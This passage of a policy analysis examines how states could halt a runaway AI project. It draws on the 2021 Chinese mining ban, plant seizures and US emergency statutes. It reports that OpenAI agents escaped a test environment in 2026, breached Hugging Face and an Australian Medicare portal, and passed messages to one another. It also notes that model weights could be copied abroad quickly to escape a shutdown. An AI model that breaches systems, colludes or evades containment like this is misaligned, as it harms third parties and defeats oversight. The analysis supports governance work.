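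Cutting off water works quickly only against sites that cool themselves by evaporation. Removing each kilowatt-hour of heat this way takes about 1.5 litres of water. A 600 MW site that removed all its heat by evaporation would use about 22 million litres a day, too much to bring in by truck. But many new sites circulate the same water in a closed loop and remove the heat with fans, so a water cut-off would barely affect them. Through Abbott's audit, Texas is asking each project which cooling system it will use, so the state may soon know where a water cut-off would work.

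Revoking an air permit is the slowest way to stop a turbine that is already running. The regulator usually has to give the permit holder a hearing first, and the operator can keep its turbines running while it contests the revocation. Federal officials may also side with the operator, as they have in the dispute over the Memphis turbines.

On 21 September, Abbott tried to delay new sites by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which regulates air pollution and rainwater runoff from building sites, to stop issuing permits to data centres. In October, the campaign groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance noticed that the agency was still clearing some construction permits. According to KETR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), the agency said it had suspended the permits, and it eventually shut down its whole automated filing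 system and required paper applications. It was issuing permits normally again by 16 November, eight weeks after Abbott's letter, although ERCOT had not finished the report that the halt was supposed to wait for. A governor's stop order can therefore take weeks to become fully effective, even when his own agency is willing to carry it out.

To cut all power to the 600 MW site within a day, the state would need the utility to disconnect it from the grid, the pipeline company to close the gas valve, and someone to shut off the diesel generators. The utility and the pipeline company can act from outside the site, but the generators stand beside the buildings with two days of fuel in their tanks, so officials would have to go in to stop them.

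## China's 2021 closure of cryptocurrency mines

In June 2021, Chinese officials shut down cryptocurrency mines by cutting off their electricity. Texas law does not allow ERCOT to shut down an industry's computing sites this way. In cryptocurrency mining, machines compete to add the next batch of transactions to a currency's public ledger. Each machine guesses trillions of numbers a second until one passes a mathematical test, and the owner of the first machine to succeed receives new coins. The combined guessing speed of all the machines mining Bitcoin is called the hashrate, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

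China's Bitcoin mines used about 86 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2020, according to a Rystad Energy estimate in Fortune (2021). That is an average of 9.8 GW, nearly eight times the IT power of Colossus 2. Most of the mines shut down within six weeks of the first announcement, but some never closed, and worldwide mining recovered within about six months.

### From a committee meeting to a power cut

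The State Council, China's cabinet, made the announcement as a remark in the minutes of a meeting that its Financial Stability and Development Committee held under Vice Premier Liu He on Friday 21 May 2021. It published the minutes at 10 pm that night, according to The Block's *China's bitcoin crackdown comment sparks USDT sell-off on OTC desks* (2021). The committee vowed to crack down on Bitcoin mining and trading to prevent financial risks (Caixin Global, 2021), but TechNode (2021) noted a few days later that the authorities had released no specific policy on mining.

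Local governments had to act on the remark, and some had reason not to. Authorities in remote areas had welcomed miners for the revenue they brought in, according to Fortune (2021). Inner Mongolia nevertheless asked the public to report miners, and *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (Carbon Brief, 2021) described one region's proposal for tough penalties. *China's Cryptocurrency Crackdown* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) names Qinghai, Xinjiang and Yunnan as the next to act. Miners in Sichuan hoped to be spared because they ran on hydropower, which is plentiful there in the rainy season.

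On Friday 18 June, Sichuan's planning commission and energy bureau ordered the closure of every mine in the province. The provincial branch of State Grid, the state-owned utility, had already identified 26 suspected mines, which had to shut down by Sunday. The order also told power companies to check their other customers and immediately cut off any mine they found, according to a translation published by CoinDesk. China Banking News reported that the companies had until 25 June to report back. Officials would monitor the shutdown through daily reports of electricity use, according to Verdict.

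Chinese media said the power was off by 20 June. Mining pools are groups whose members combine their machines and share the rewards. The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge* (2021) found that three of the five largest pools lost 10 to 22% of their hashrate within a day of the Sichuan order. Worldwide hashrate reached its low on 27 June, nine days after the order and 37 days after the committee's statement.

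The national rule came last, on 24 September, when the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, published a notice banning new mines. Local governments' energy-saving assessments would take into account how well they kept new mines out, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

Sichuan could act in a weekend because the utility already had a list of suspected mines and answered to the state. But mine owners had had four weeks' warning since the committee's statement, long enough to start moving machines.

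### Why the statistics showed zero

The best-known figures on the ban come from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance. Its *Methodology* explains that a few mining pools locate their members by IP address and send Cambridge the totals for each country. These pools cover only 32 to 38% of global hashrate, and most were once headquartered in China. Cambridge assumes that the rest of the industry is spread across countries in the same proportions.

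| Month | World hashrate (EH/s) | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | – | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | – | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 121 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| September 2021 | 137 | 22.3% | – | – |
| January 2022 | 188 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

The world totals are calculated from Cambridge's national figures. China's share had already fallen by more than a third before the ban. It went to zero in July and August, then rose to 22.3% in September.

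Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) suggests that many miners had never stopped, which is a better explanation than secret sites, since sites for 30 EH/s of machines could hardly have been built in one month. These miners had connected to their pools through servers abroad, so a pool might count a machine in Sichuan as Irish. In August the data placed about 11 EH/s in Ireland and Germany, where the researchers knew of no significant mining. Connecting through a foreign server costs a miner money, because the delay can let a competitor's answer arrive first. As the miners grew more confident, they seem to have switched to servers inside China, and the pools began to count them as Chinese again.

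The totals support this explanation. Hashrate reported outside China fell from 121 to 106 EH/s between August and September, while the industry abroad was growing. Much of that 15 EH/s had probably been in China all along. The other 15 EH/s of China's 30 EH/s could have come from machines that owners switched off in June and later restarted, or from an error in the sample.

Miners can disguise a machine's location, but shutting it down still lowers the world's total mining capacity, which analysts infer from how quickly miners complete new batches of transactions. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that this total fell by 38% in June. If China still had its April share of 46% and mining elsewhere held steady, about 83% of Chinese capacity stopped. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down* gives a slightly higher figure in its title.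 China's share may have fallen further by June, in which case the shutdown was more complete than either figure indicates.

On 21 December, just under six months after the low, worldwide hashrate was almost back to its pre-ban level. By February 2022 it had set a record.

### Where the machines went

Before the ban, Chinese miners moved their machines every year from Xinjiang, which relied mainly on coal, to Sichuan for the cheap hydropower of the rainy season, and later moved them back. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, calculated that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the 2020 season. After the ban, they had to find space abroad. A North American miner told The Information that some sold their machines second-hand or sent them to places such as Kazakhstan.

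The national shares overstate how many machines had arrived elsewhere by August. Removing a country with 46% of the total multiplies every other country's share by about 1.85, even if no machines are added anywhere. This alone would have raised the American share to about 31% and Kazakhstan's to 15%, leaving only the last three or four points of each of those gains to explain. Russia's share was lower than this calculation predicts.

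American hashrate rose from 43 EH/s in August 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022, but American firms were also buying new machines, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from machines moved out of China. Kazakhstan's hashrate reached 27 EH/s in October, but power outages and a week-long internet shutdown later forced miners there to suspend work. The government then raised taxes on miners and began pursuing unregistered mines.

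### Searching for hidden mines

Authorities found mines mainly through their electricity use. *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021) reports that in November 2021 the planning commission said it would focus on industrial-scale mining and mining by state-owned entities, and would consider punitive tariffs for miners who paid household electricity prices. Global Times' *China's top economic planner further regulates virtual currency mining* (2021) also described a campaign against small "family workshops". Such operations are hard to detect from meter readings, and according to Cambridge, miners hid mainly by using small, scattered sites and off-grid power.

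Other operators disguised their mines as cloud-computing businesses or data centres, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿*. In 2022 Shanghai's economy and information technology commission (上海市经济信息化委, 2022) told every data-centre operator in the city to check its own sites and its customers for mining. Operators had to sign a pledge by 25 June, and those who broke the pledge would face higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

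Five years after the ban, China is still the world's third-largest Bitcoin miner. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Hashrate Index, 2025) put China's hashrate at about 145 EH/s in late 2025, and a report with the same title (Philpot, 2026) put it at about 115 EH/s, or 12.2% of the world total. These estimates combine pool data with machine sales and the spread of mining software, so they are not directly comparable with Cambridge's.

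Outsiders still find it hard to measure a shutdown, as inspections in Xinjiang in December 2025 showed. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, reported that up to 100 EH/s was going offline. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) compared individual pools' figures and found that American miners had cut their power use during a cold snap that same weekend. Within days, only about 20 EH/s was still offline. Some Xinjiang miners may have switched off for the inspections and then quietly restarted.

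By Harper's figures, 115 EH/s of modern machines would draw about 1.5 GW, and older machines would need more. The ban may therefore have cut the industry's electricity use by up to 85%, but the remaining mines still draw more power than the chips at New Carlisle. Their survival doesn't prove that the state can't find them. TheEnergyMag suggests that officials tolerated mining in remote parts of Xinjiang as long as operators kept quiet, until some boasted about it on social media. The policy hasn't softened. A February 2026 notice from eight government bodies still requires officials to find and close existing mines and allow no new ones, according to *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考* (廖 and 夏, 2026).

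### Mines and AI clusters

| | Cryptocurrency mines | Frontier AI clusters | An AI shutdown would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of site | From a few machines in a house to large farms | 636 to 1,246 MW of IT power at the five largest | Easier, because officials know where the sites are |
| Links between chips | None needed, since each machine guesses alone | Very fast links for training, far fewer for inference | Easier for training, harder for inference |
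| Cooling | Fans, in almost any shed | Liquid cooling for the newest racks | Easier, because few buildings can take the chips |
| Portability | One person can carry a machine | Racks weigh over a tonne, but the weights fit on a disk | Easier for the chips, harder for the model |
| Owners | Many, often anonymous | A few large companies | Easier to order, harder to impose on an unwilling owner |

AI training's need for fast links between chips is probably a government's biggest advantage. A miner can split one farm into a hundred small ones and lose almost no output, so a mining ban has to reach every site. If officials closing New Carlisle missed a sixth of its chips, as Chinese officials may have missed a sixth of the country's mines, the developer would keep about 136,000 H100 equivalents. Those chips would make a powerful cluster in one building, but scattered across a thousand garages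 they would be useful mainly for inference.

Cooling limits relocation too. A modern mining machine draws about 3 kW and needs only moving air to cool it. One of Nvidia's 72-chip racks draws over 100 kW and needs pipes that carry the heat to equipment outside. A developer could truck its racks out before a shutdown, but they would sit idle without a suitable building. Older servers with air-cooled chips are easier to install elsewhere, and smugglers have transported them successfully.

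A government would have much less leverage over an AI developer, because model weights are easier to move than mining hardware. Chinese miners had to ship their machines and find new sites, which is one reason mining took months to recover worldwide. A developer that already rents computing power in another country only has to send a file, and a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. With four weeks' warning, which Beijing gave the miners, the developer could also move its research if it had enough chips available elsewhere. An effective order would have to come without notice and cut the site's network connection as well as its power.

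Sichuan's method also depended on miners buying their electricity from the grid, which let utilities cut off their power without entering a mine. It would be much less effective against an AI site with its own turbines, such as Colossus 2.

Having few owners makes an order easy to deliver, since a call to Amazon would reach all of New Carlisle. But a large company can hire lawyers and lobby, and other people depend on its computers, whereas nobody but the owner loses a service when a mine shuts down. Ethan Vera, an executive at the mining company Luxor, told Philpot that mines can power down instantly, which the AI sites replacing them cannot yet do.

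Chinese officials also had little reason to protect mining, which used scarce power and, in their view, contributed little to the economy. They were already planning data centres to replace the provinces' lost revenue, according to Central Banking's *China abandons cryptocurrencies under the PBoC (this time it’s for real)*. Beijing wants the AI industry to grow, so a similar order against a leading Chinese developer would meet more resistance inside the government.

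## Seizing plants, from the 1952 steel mills to Nexperia

A data centre with its own generators can keep running after the utility disconnects it, so a state that wants to stop one may have to take control of the site. The US government took over most of the country's steel mills in 1952, and Britain took over the Scunthorpe steelworks in April 2025. That autumn the Dutch government gave itself a veto over decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia. All three governments wanted to keep production going. Officials dealing with a runaway AI project would want to shut the machines down, and seizure laws rarely provide for that.

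### Truman and the steel mills

On 8 April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The steelworkers' union had called a nationwide strike for 12:01 am the next day. Truman did not rely on any particular statute, and his lawyers claimed that he had "inherent power" to prevent a national catastrophe.

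Sawyer could take over an industry overnight because he changed almost nothing in it. He told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. The companies still collected their revenue and could pay dividends. The main difference was that Sawyer could now set wages and working conditions, the subject of the dispute.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge blocked the seizure on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day. The Supreme Court agreed on 3 May to hear the case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), and ruled against Truman by six votes to three on 2 June. The mills went back to their owners, and the union went on strike.

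Truman had therefore held the mills for almost eight weeks without legal authority. A seizure of that length might be enough to deal with a runaway AI project. But the steel companies' presidents cooperated, so he never had to deal with a refusal. An AI developer would have more reason to resist an order to stop than a steelmaker had to resist an order to keep working.

### Scunthorpe, April 2025

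The last blast furnaces in the United Kingdom are at British Steel's Scunthorpe site. Jingye, a Chinese company, bought British Steel for £70 million in 2020. The furnaces were losing £700,000 a day, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*. On 24 March 2025 the government offered Jingye £500 million to help replace them with electric furnaces, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026). The two sides could not agree. Ministers feared that the furnaces would close, and they had little time to act because a blast furnace that goes cold is very hard to restart.

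Parliament met on Saturday 12 April to consider a new law that ministers had requested. Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act* lists the bill's introduction, all its Commons stages and its final approval under that date. Jingye Steel (2026) reports that the whole process took six hours. The powers took effect the same day.

The UK's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets the business secretary give a steel company written directions about its plant. If the company disobeys, or he sees a risk that it will, he can do anything with the plant that the company could do. He may enter by force, sign contracts and appoint directors. Anyone on the site, and anyone else who deals with the company, must give him the help he reasonably requires. People who refuse without a reasonable excuse face up to two years in prison.

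Similar powers would be very useful at a data centre, because officials could compel the landlord and the developer's engineers to help without waiting for them to disobey. But the business secretary may use the Act only to secure the "continued and safe use" of a steelmaker's assets. It lets him forbid a particular way of using a furnace, but not close the works. Britain would need a different law to shut down a data centre. Parliament could perhaps pass one in a day too, if it were willing and a bill were already drafted.

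The furnaces stayed lit, but by the end of January 2026 the government had spent £377 million, or around £1.3 million a day, according to the National Audit Office's *Government spends £377 million in 9 months to keep British Steel's Scunthorpe*. The office also found that the business department had intervened without a clear exit strategy. Ministers failed to find a buyer, and Parliament passed a second law that let them take ownership on 16 July 2026. By then the cost had reached about £640 million, as M and Khushi reported in *Britain nationalises British Steel to protect domestic steelmaking*.

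Jingye says that the government refused reasonable compensation on the grounds that British Steel had "no value". It has begun consultations under an investment treaty and reserves the right to go to international arbitration. An independent valuer will decide whether the government owes it anything (Tükenmez 2026, *UK government nationalizes British Steel to safeguard domestic steelmaking*). Jingye was still demanding payment in late August (Arnoldi 2026, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*).

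### Nexperia and the factory in China

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law from 1952, the same year as Truman's seizure. He feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was putting its European technology and production at risk. The order barred Nexperia for a year from moving assets or making major changes to its business without permission, and it allowed Karremans to block or reverse the company's decisions. Normal production could continue. On 1 October an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang at the request of other Nexperia executives.

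On 4 October, eight days before the Dutch government publicly announced its order, China's commerce ministry retaliated by barring Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting certain products. About 70% of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, the stage in which a factory encases the chip and adds its connectors. The Chinese subsidiary told its staff they did not have to follow instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen, and in late October headquarters stopped sending it silicon wafers. Carmakers warned of shortages, and Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico.

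China began to allow some exports again in November, after a trade truce with the United States. On 19 November, 50 days after issuing his order, Karremans suspended it as a gesture of goodwill. The court's suspension of Zhang remained in place.

The Dutch order took effect at once in the Netherlands, but Karremans could not enforce it at Nexperia's factory in China. A government that took over an AI developer's headquarters could have the same trouble controlling the developer's chips in another country, especially if that country wanted the project to continue.

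### Justice Jackson's test

American lawyers usually judge a presidential seizure by the opinion that Justice Robert Jackson wrote in the steel case. He agreed with the majority but added a way of measuring a president's power against what Congress had done:

- **Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its greatest, and anyone challenging a seizure has a heavy burden of persuasion.
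- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president has to rely on his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The result is likely to depend more on events than on abstract legal theory.
- **The act goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress.** The president's power is "at its lowest ebb". A court can uphold him only by finding that Congress has no say over the subject.

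Truman's seizure counted as an act that defied Congress. The government admitted that no statute authorised it. Congress had already passed laws on when officials could take over private plants, and Truman had used none of them. In 1947 Congress had also rejected an amendment that would have allowed such seizures in labour disputes.

Suppose a president ordered the Commerce Department to seize Amazon's New Carlisle data center because an Anthropic system there was out of control. If no statute covered the case, government lawyers would say that Congress had never considered seizing computers to shut them down, so its silence left the president some room to act. Amazon would reply that Congress has set conditions for seizing plants, and that a president who ignores them defies Congress as Truman did.

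Amazon's argument is closer to Jackson's reasoning, because he considered the laws on seizing private property in general, not only those about strikes. The government's case would be stronger if the danger were immediate and officials wanted only to switch the machines off for a few days. They could also argue that halting a dangerous machine is different from taking over a business to run it.

In the same case, Justice William Douglas also pointed out that the government must pay for property it takes for public use, even for a week, and that only Congress can raise the money. He concluded that a seizure is lawful only if Congress authorises it or approves it afterwards. Truman reported to Congress the morning after his order and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

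### What the existing statutes require

| Law | What would have to be true | What the president could do |
|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. § 3816 | The owner has refused or failed to fill a government order for military or nuclear supplies | Take the plant and run it to produce what the government needs |
| 10 U.S.C. § 4882 | The country is at war or war is imminent, and the owner has refused an order for necessary products | Take the plant |
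| Defense Production Act, Title II | Congress has revived the power, which has lapsed | Requisition property needed for defence |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The president has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad, and a foreign country or person has an interest in the property | Freeze the property and prohibit dealings in it |
| Communications Act, § 606(c) | The president has proclaimed a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, and the servers count as covered devices | Close the equipment or take control of it |

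50 U.S.C. § 3816, which was already law in 1952, lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the former Atomic Energy Commission, whose functions other agencies now hold. The supplier must put that order ahead of its other work. If it refuses or fails to comply, the president may take "immediate possession" of any of its plants and must pay a fair rental.

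The seizure may be immediate, but a preceding order worth more than $25 million requires written notice to two congressional committees, followed by 60 days of continuous session in which neither chamber objects. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per H100 equivalent, the whole of New Carlisle would cost about $1.6 million an hour, so an order for the site would pass $25 million in about 15 hours.

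Government lawyers could instead try placing a small order and seizing the site if Amazon refused it, but Amazon could accept the order. The lawyers would also have to show that computing time is an "article" and that Congress had approved buying it only for the military. Even if they met these conditions, the law provides for running the plant, so an order to leave the chips idle would be hard to justify.

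**10 U.S.C. § 4882**, *Industrial mobilization*, covers products that a company usually makes or can make, but only in wartime or when war is imminent. A runaway AI project would not by itself meet that condition.

Title II of the Defense Production Act gave the Truman administration the power to requisition property, but the administration did not use it to seize the steel mills in 1952. Its lawyers called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis". *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists only Titles I, III and VII as still in force, so Congress would have to restore the requisition power.

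Presidents mostly use the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (**IEEPA**) for sanctions. A freeze under the act could stop a developer faster than troops could, because the developer's banks, Amazon and its other American suppliers would have to stop dealing with it unless the Treasury licensed them. The freeze would have much the same effect as Hegseth's social media post, but it would have a basis in statute.

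The main difficulty is that the threat must come wholly or largely from outside the United States. A Chinese company's servers in Ohio might qualify if the company threatened national security. A model that Anthropic had trained and lost control of in Indiana probably would not, though a foreign government's theft of its weights would strengthen the case for seizure. Foreign investors may give the government the foreign "interest" in the property that it needs, but they don't make a domestic threat foreign.

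In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA does not include imposing tariffs. The ruling left intact the ordinary power to freeze foreign property, but it suggests that the justices will look closely at new uses of the law. Lawyers would also argue about the law's exemption for "informational materials", which Legion LegalTech invoked in its June lawsuit over Fable.

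Section 606(c) of the Communications Act covers radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. *Existing Authorities* lists servers as a possible target but describes use of the power as unlikely. The wording is a serious obstacle, because a covered device must be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Servers emit some radio noise, but it isn't used for navigation.

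Section 606(d) is better suited to the cables leading into a data centre. If the president proclaims a war or a threat of war, he may close facilities for wire communication or put them under government control. That could isolate a site and stop it from sending out copies of a model, though the chips inside would keep working.

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) considers whether a president could use IEEPA or the Communications Act to force developers into a government review system, and concludes that courts would probably reject such stretched readings. Judges might be more willing to tolerate an emergency seizure for a short time, but none of these statutes clearly covers a runaway domestic project.

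Even an unlawful seizure might last long enough to serve its purpose. The first injunction against Truman came 22 days after his order, and Judge Lin took 27 days to block Hegseth's ban. A temporary restraining order could come much sooner.

### Inside a seized data centre

If federal officers entered the New Carlisle data centre with a valid order, they would control the buildings, chips and electrical equipment. Amazon's technicians could show them which breakers to open and how to stop the generators. Shutting down a data centre is much easier than shutting down a blast furnace, because going cold doesn't permanently damage the chips.

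The officers might also want to know what the AI system had done and whether it had sent copies of itself elsewhere. Much of the evidence would be in the servers' working memory, which is erased when the power goes off. The stored files may be encrypted, and the keys may be in another building or controlled by Anthropic's staff in San Francisco. Cutting the power would stop the computing, but it could also leave the officers unable to read the disks.

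Officials could disconnect the network first and leave the servers on while specialists copied the memory. That would prevent anyone from wiping the machines remotely and stop the model from sending out more copies of itself, but the model would keep running inside the site. If officials thought it might damage the equipment or had found another way to communicate, they would have to cut the power and accept the loss of evidence.

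Keeping a seized site running would be harder. Officials might want to do so if hospitals or other customers depended on the same servers. The people who run Amazon's building may not know how to operate Anthropic's software, and Anthropic's engineers may work hundreds of miles away. The officers would also need valid credentials, the passwords and digital certificates that authorize someone to give a system commands.

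Truman and the British government kept the existing workforce, which had good reasons to keep the plants open. But Anthropic's engineers might disagree with a seizure and resign. Section 3816 makes it a crime for a supplier to refuse a priority order, but it doesn't require individual engineers to run a seized plant. The British steel law does cover individuals, yet even a cooperative engineer might need a colleague's approval to unlock a sensitive system.

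Electricity alone would cost roughly $1.1 million to $1.8 million a day at New Carlisle, assuming a price of $60 per megawatt-hour and Epoch's ranges for overhead and average use. That is close to the daily cost of keeping the Scunthorpe furnaces alight.

The weights would cause the most difficulty. A government that seizes a steel mill stops the owner from making steel there. After seizing New Carlisle, officials might hold only one of many copies of Claude, and unless they secured every large site at about the same time, Anthropic could carry on elsewhere. Even then, they would need the company's records to work out whether anyone still had a copy.

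### Nationalising AI laboratories

Some writers expect governments to take charge of AI laboratories before an emergency forces them to. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would start a national AI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a start-up should not control technology with such military power. He expected the project to resemble a partnership with the companies more than a forcible takeover.

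National ownership would remove some obstacles to stopping a project. The government would already control the buildings, employ the engineers and know where the copies of the model were. If it owned several laboratories, it could also stop them from racing one another. But the same officials would be responsible both for the project's success and for stopping it, and they might be reluctant to stop it if they believed China was close behind.

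In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed a crash government programme to build superintelligence. They argued that China would not stand by while the United States pursued a decisive advantage, and might respond with sabotage. Their objection is to a race for dominance, whoever owns the laboratory, so it would apply less to a government that took over a laboratory to slow the work down, provided Beijing believed that was the purpose.

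*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers merging Western efforts. Forethought's main concern was that a single project would concentrate too much power. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives that concern some support, because if the government had owned the company, nobody outside the government would have had the power to refuse its terms. One dispute can't settle how a national laboratory would behave, but a law creating one would need to give someone outside the government that power.

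Compensation would also be expensive. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, and companies usually sell only a minority of their shares when they list. Buying the whole company could cost several times that, and the government would still need money for chips and staff. Jingye is still fighting over a lossmaking company it bought for £70 million, so seizing Anthropic without an agreed price would probably lead to years of litigation.

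Nationalisation is therefore a poor response to an emergency that has already begun. Britain took 15 months to go from controlling British Steel to owning it, even though Parliament cooperated and the plant was in plain sight. Aschenbrenner's point about security is a better argument for acting early, but it doesn't require ownership. The US government already makes private defence contractors guard secrets and get security clearances for their staff. It could demand similar protection for model weights, and keep its own engineers at each laboratory with credentials that let them shut the systems down.

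## How long governments took to learn of OpenAI's 2026 incidents

Government engineers inside a laboratory could also warn officials early that something had gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, governments had to rely on companies to tell them. AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools, repeatedly got out of OpenAI's control that year. Among other places, they entered an Australian Medicare website in June and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July. Hugging Face disclosed its breach five days after it began, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible. Australia learned of the Medicare breach after 83 days, through an email to a public inbox.

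### Hugging Face, June to August

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells commercially. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What the US government could have done that day |
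|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's staff to agents misusing an internal server; they let the test run continue | Nothing, because only OpenAI knew |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the server, and took it offline | Nothing |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | Open a criminal inquiry and help Hugging Face look for the culprit |
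| 20 July | OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents, told Hugging Face and began stopping the tests | Nothing, unless one of the companies called |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | Ask OpenAI what was still running, and ask to send inspectors |
| 29 July | OpenAI found and shut down one more version of the research model | Ask for proof that no others were running |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers published their reports | Question OpenAI about the earlier warnings |

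OpenAI had its best chance to prevent the breach on 27 June. By then, on-call staff had worked out that agents were passing messages to one another through the server, but they advised that the run could continue. After the more serious discovery on 5 July, OpenAI tightened access to the server, but its incident-response leaders still did not understand why the messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed.

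Even if a government had received the 27 June alert, it might not have done any better. The alert concerned activity inside one company's network, there was no victim yet, and officials would have had to overrule the engineers who knew the system.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies linked the breach to OpenAI three days later, when OpenAI called about stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its inquiry.

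OpenAI's account of its first response mentions lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and the affected companies, but no government agency. The US government may therefore have learned that OpenAI was responsible when the public did, on 21 July. A letter like the one Lutnick sent Anthropic in June would not have stopped the tests, because that letter restricted only foreign access and the research model had only a few users, all inside OpenAI.

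OpenAI was already shutting down the models, which took longer than deciding to do so. By 23 July the company believed it had stopped all work involving that family of models. It halted training and use of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. That was nine days after OpenAI had identified its own agents as the attackers, even though its engineers had full access to the systems and strong reason to hurry. A government order would have depended on the same engineers. An inspector who accepted the company's assurance on 23 July would have missed the last version.

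Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked for the review and limited the period they could examine to 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. The Medicare breach falls outside both periods.

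### Medicare, June to October

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The dates are in Australian time. Some accounts date the breach to 18 June because it was still that day in Universal Time.

| Date (2026) | Days since the breach | What happened | What Canberra could have done that day |
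|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | An agent researching medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data | Take the portal offline, if anyone had noticed |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by this date | The same, if OpenAI had called |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | Take the portal offline and call OpenAI |
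| 11 September | 84 | The agency's staff saw the email | The same |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline | Question OpenAI, which the directorate contacted the next day |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard | Have the institute investigate the agent's behaviour |
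| 24 September | 97 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public | Demand an explanation, as Albanese did from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |

More than half of the delay passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. It found the breach while searching records of old training and testing runs after the Hugging Face incident. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The wider search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. No government could do that search itself, because OpenAI holds the records.

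OpenAI then waited at least 29 days to tell Australia. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he adds that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks when it published its Hugging Face report on 26 August, and it told the Australian government 15 days later.

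The Australian government took a further nine days to inform its most senior officials. The email arrived at 2:42 am on a Thursday in an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff spent the following Monday and Tuesday confirming the flaw, and rated the incident "low" in impact. The AI Safety Institute heard only after an adviser in a minister's office texted the agency to ask whether it had involved the institute. The adviser was concerned that people would ask when the institute had been told.

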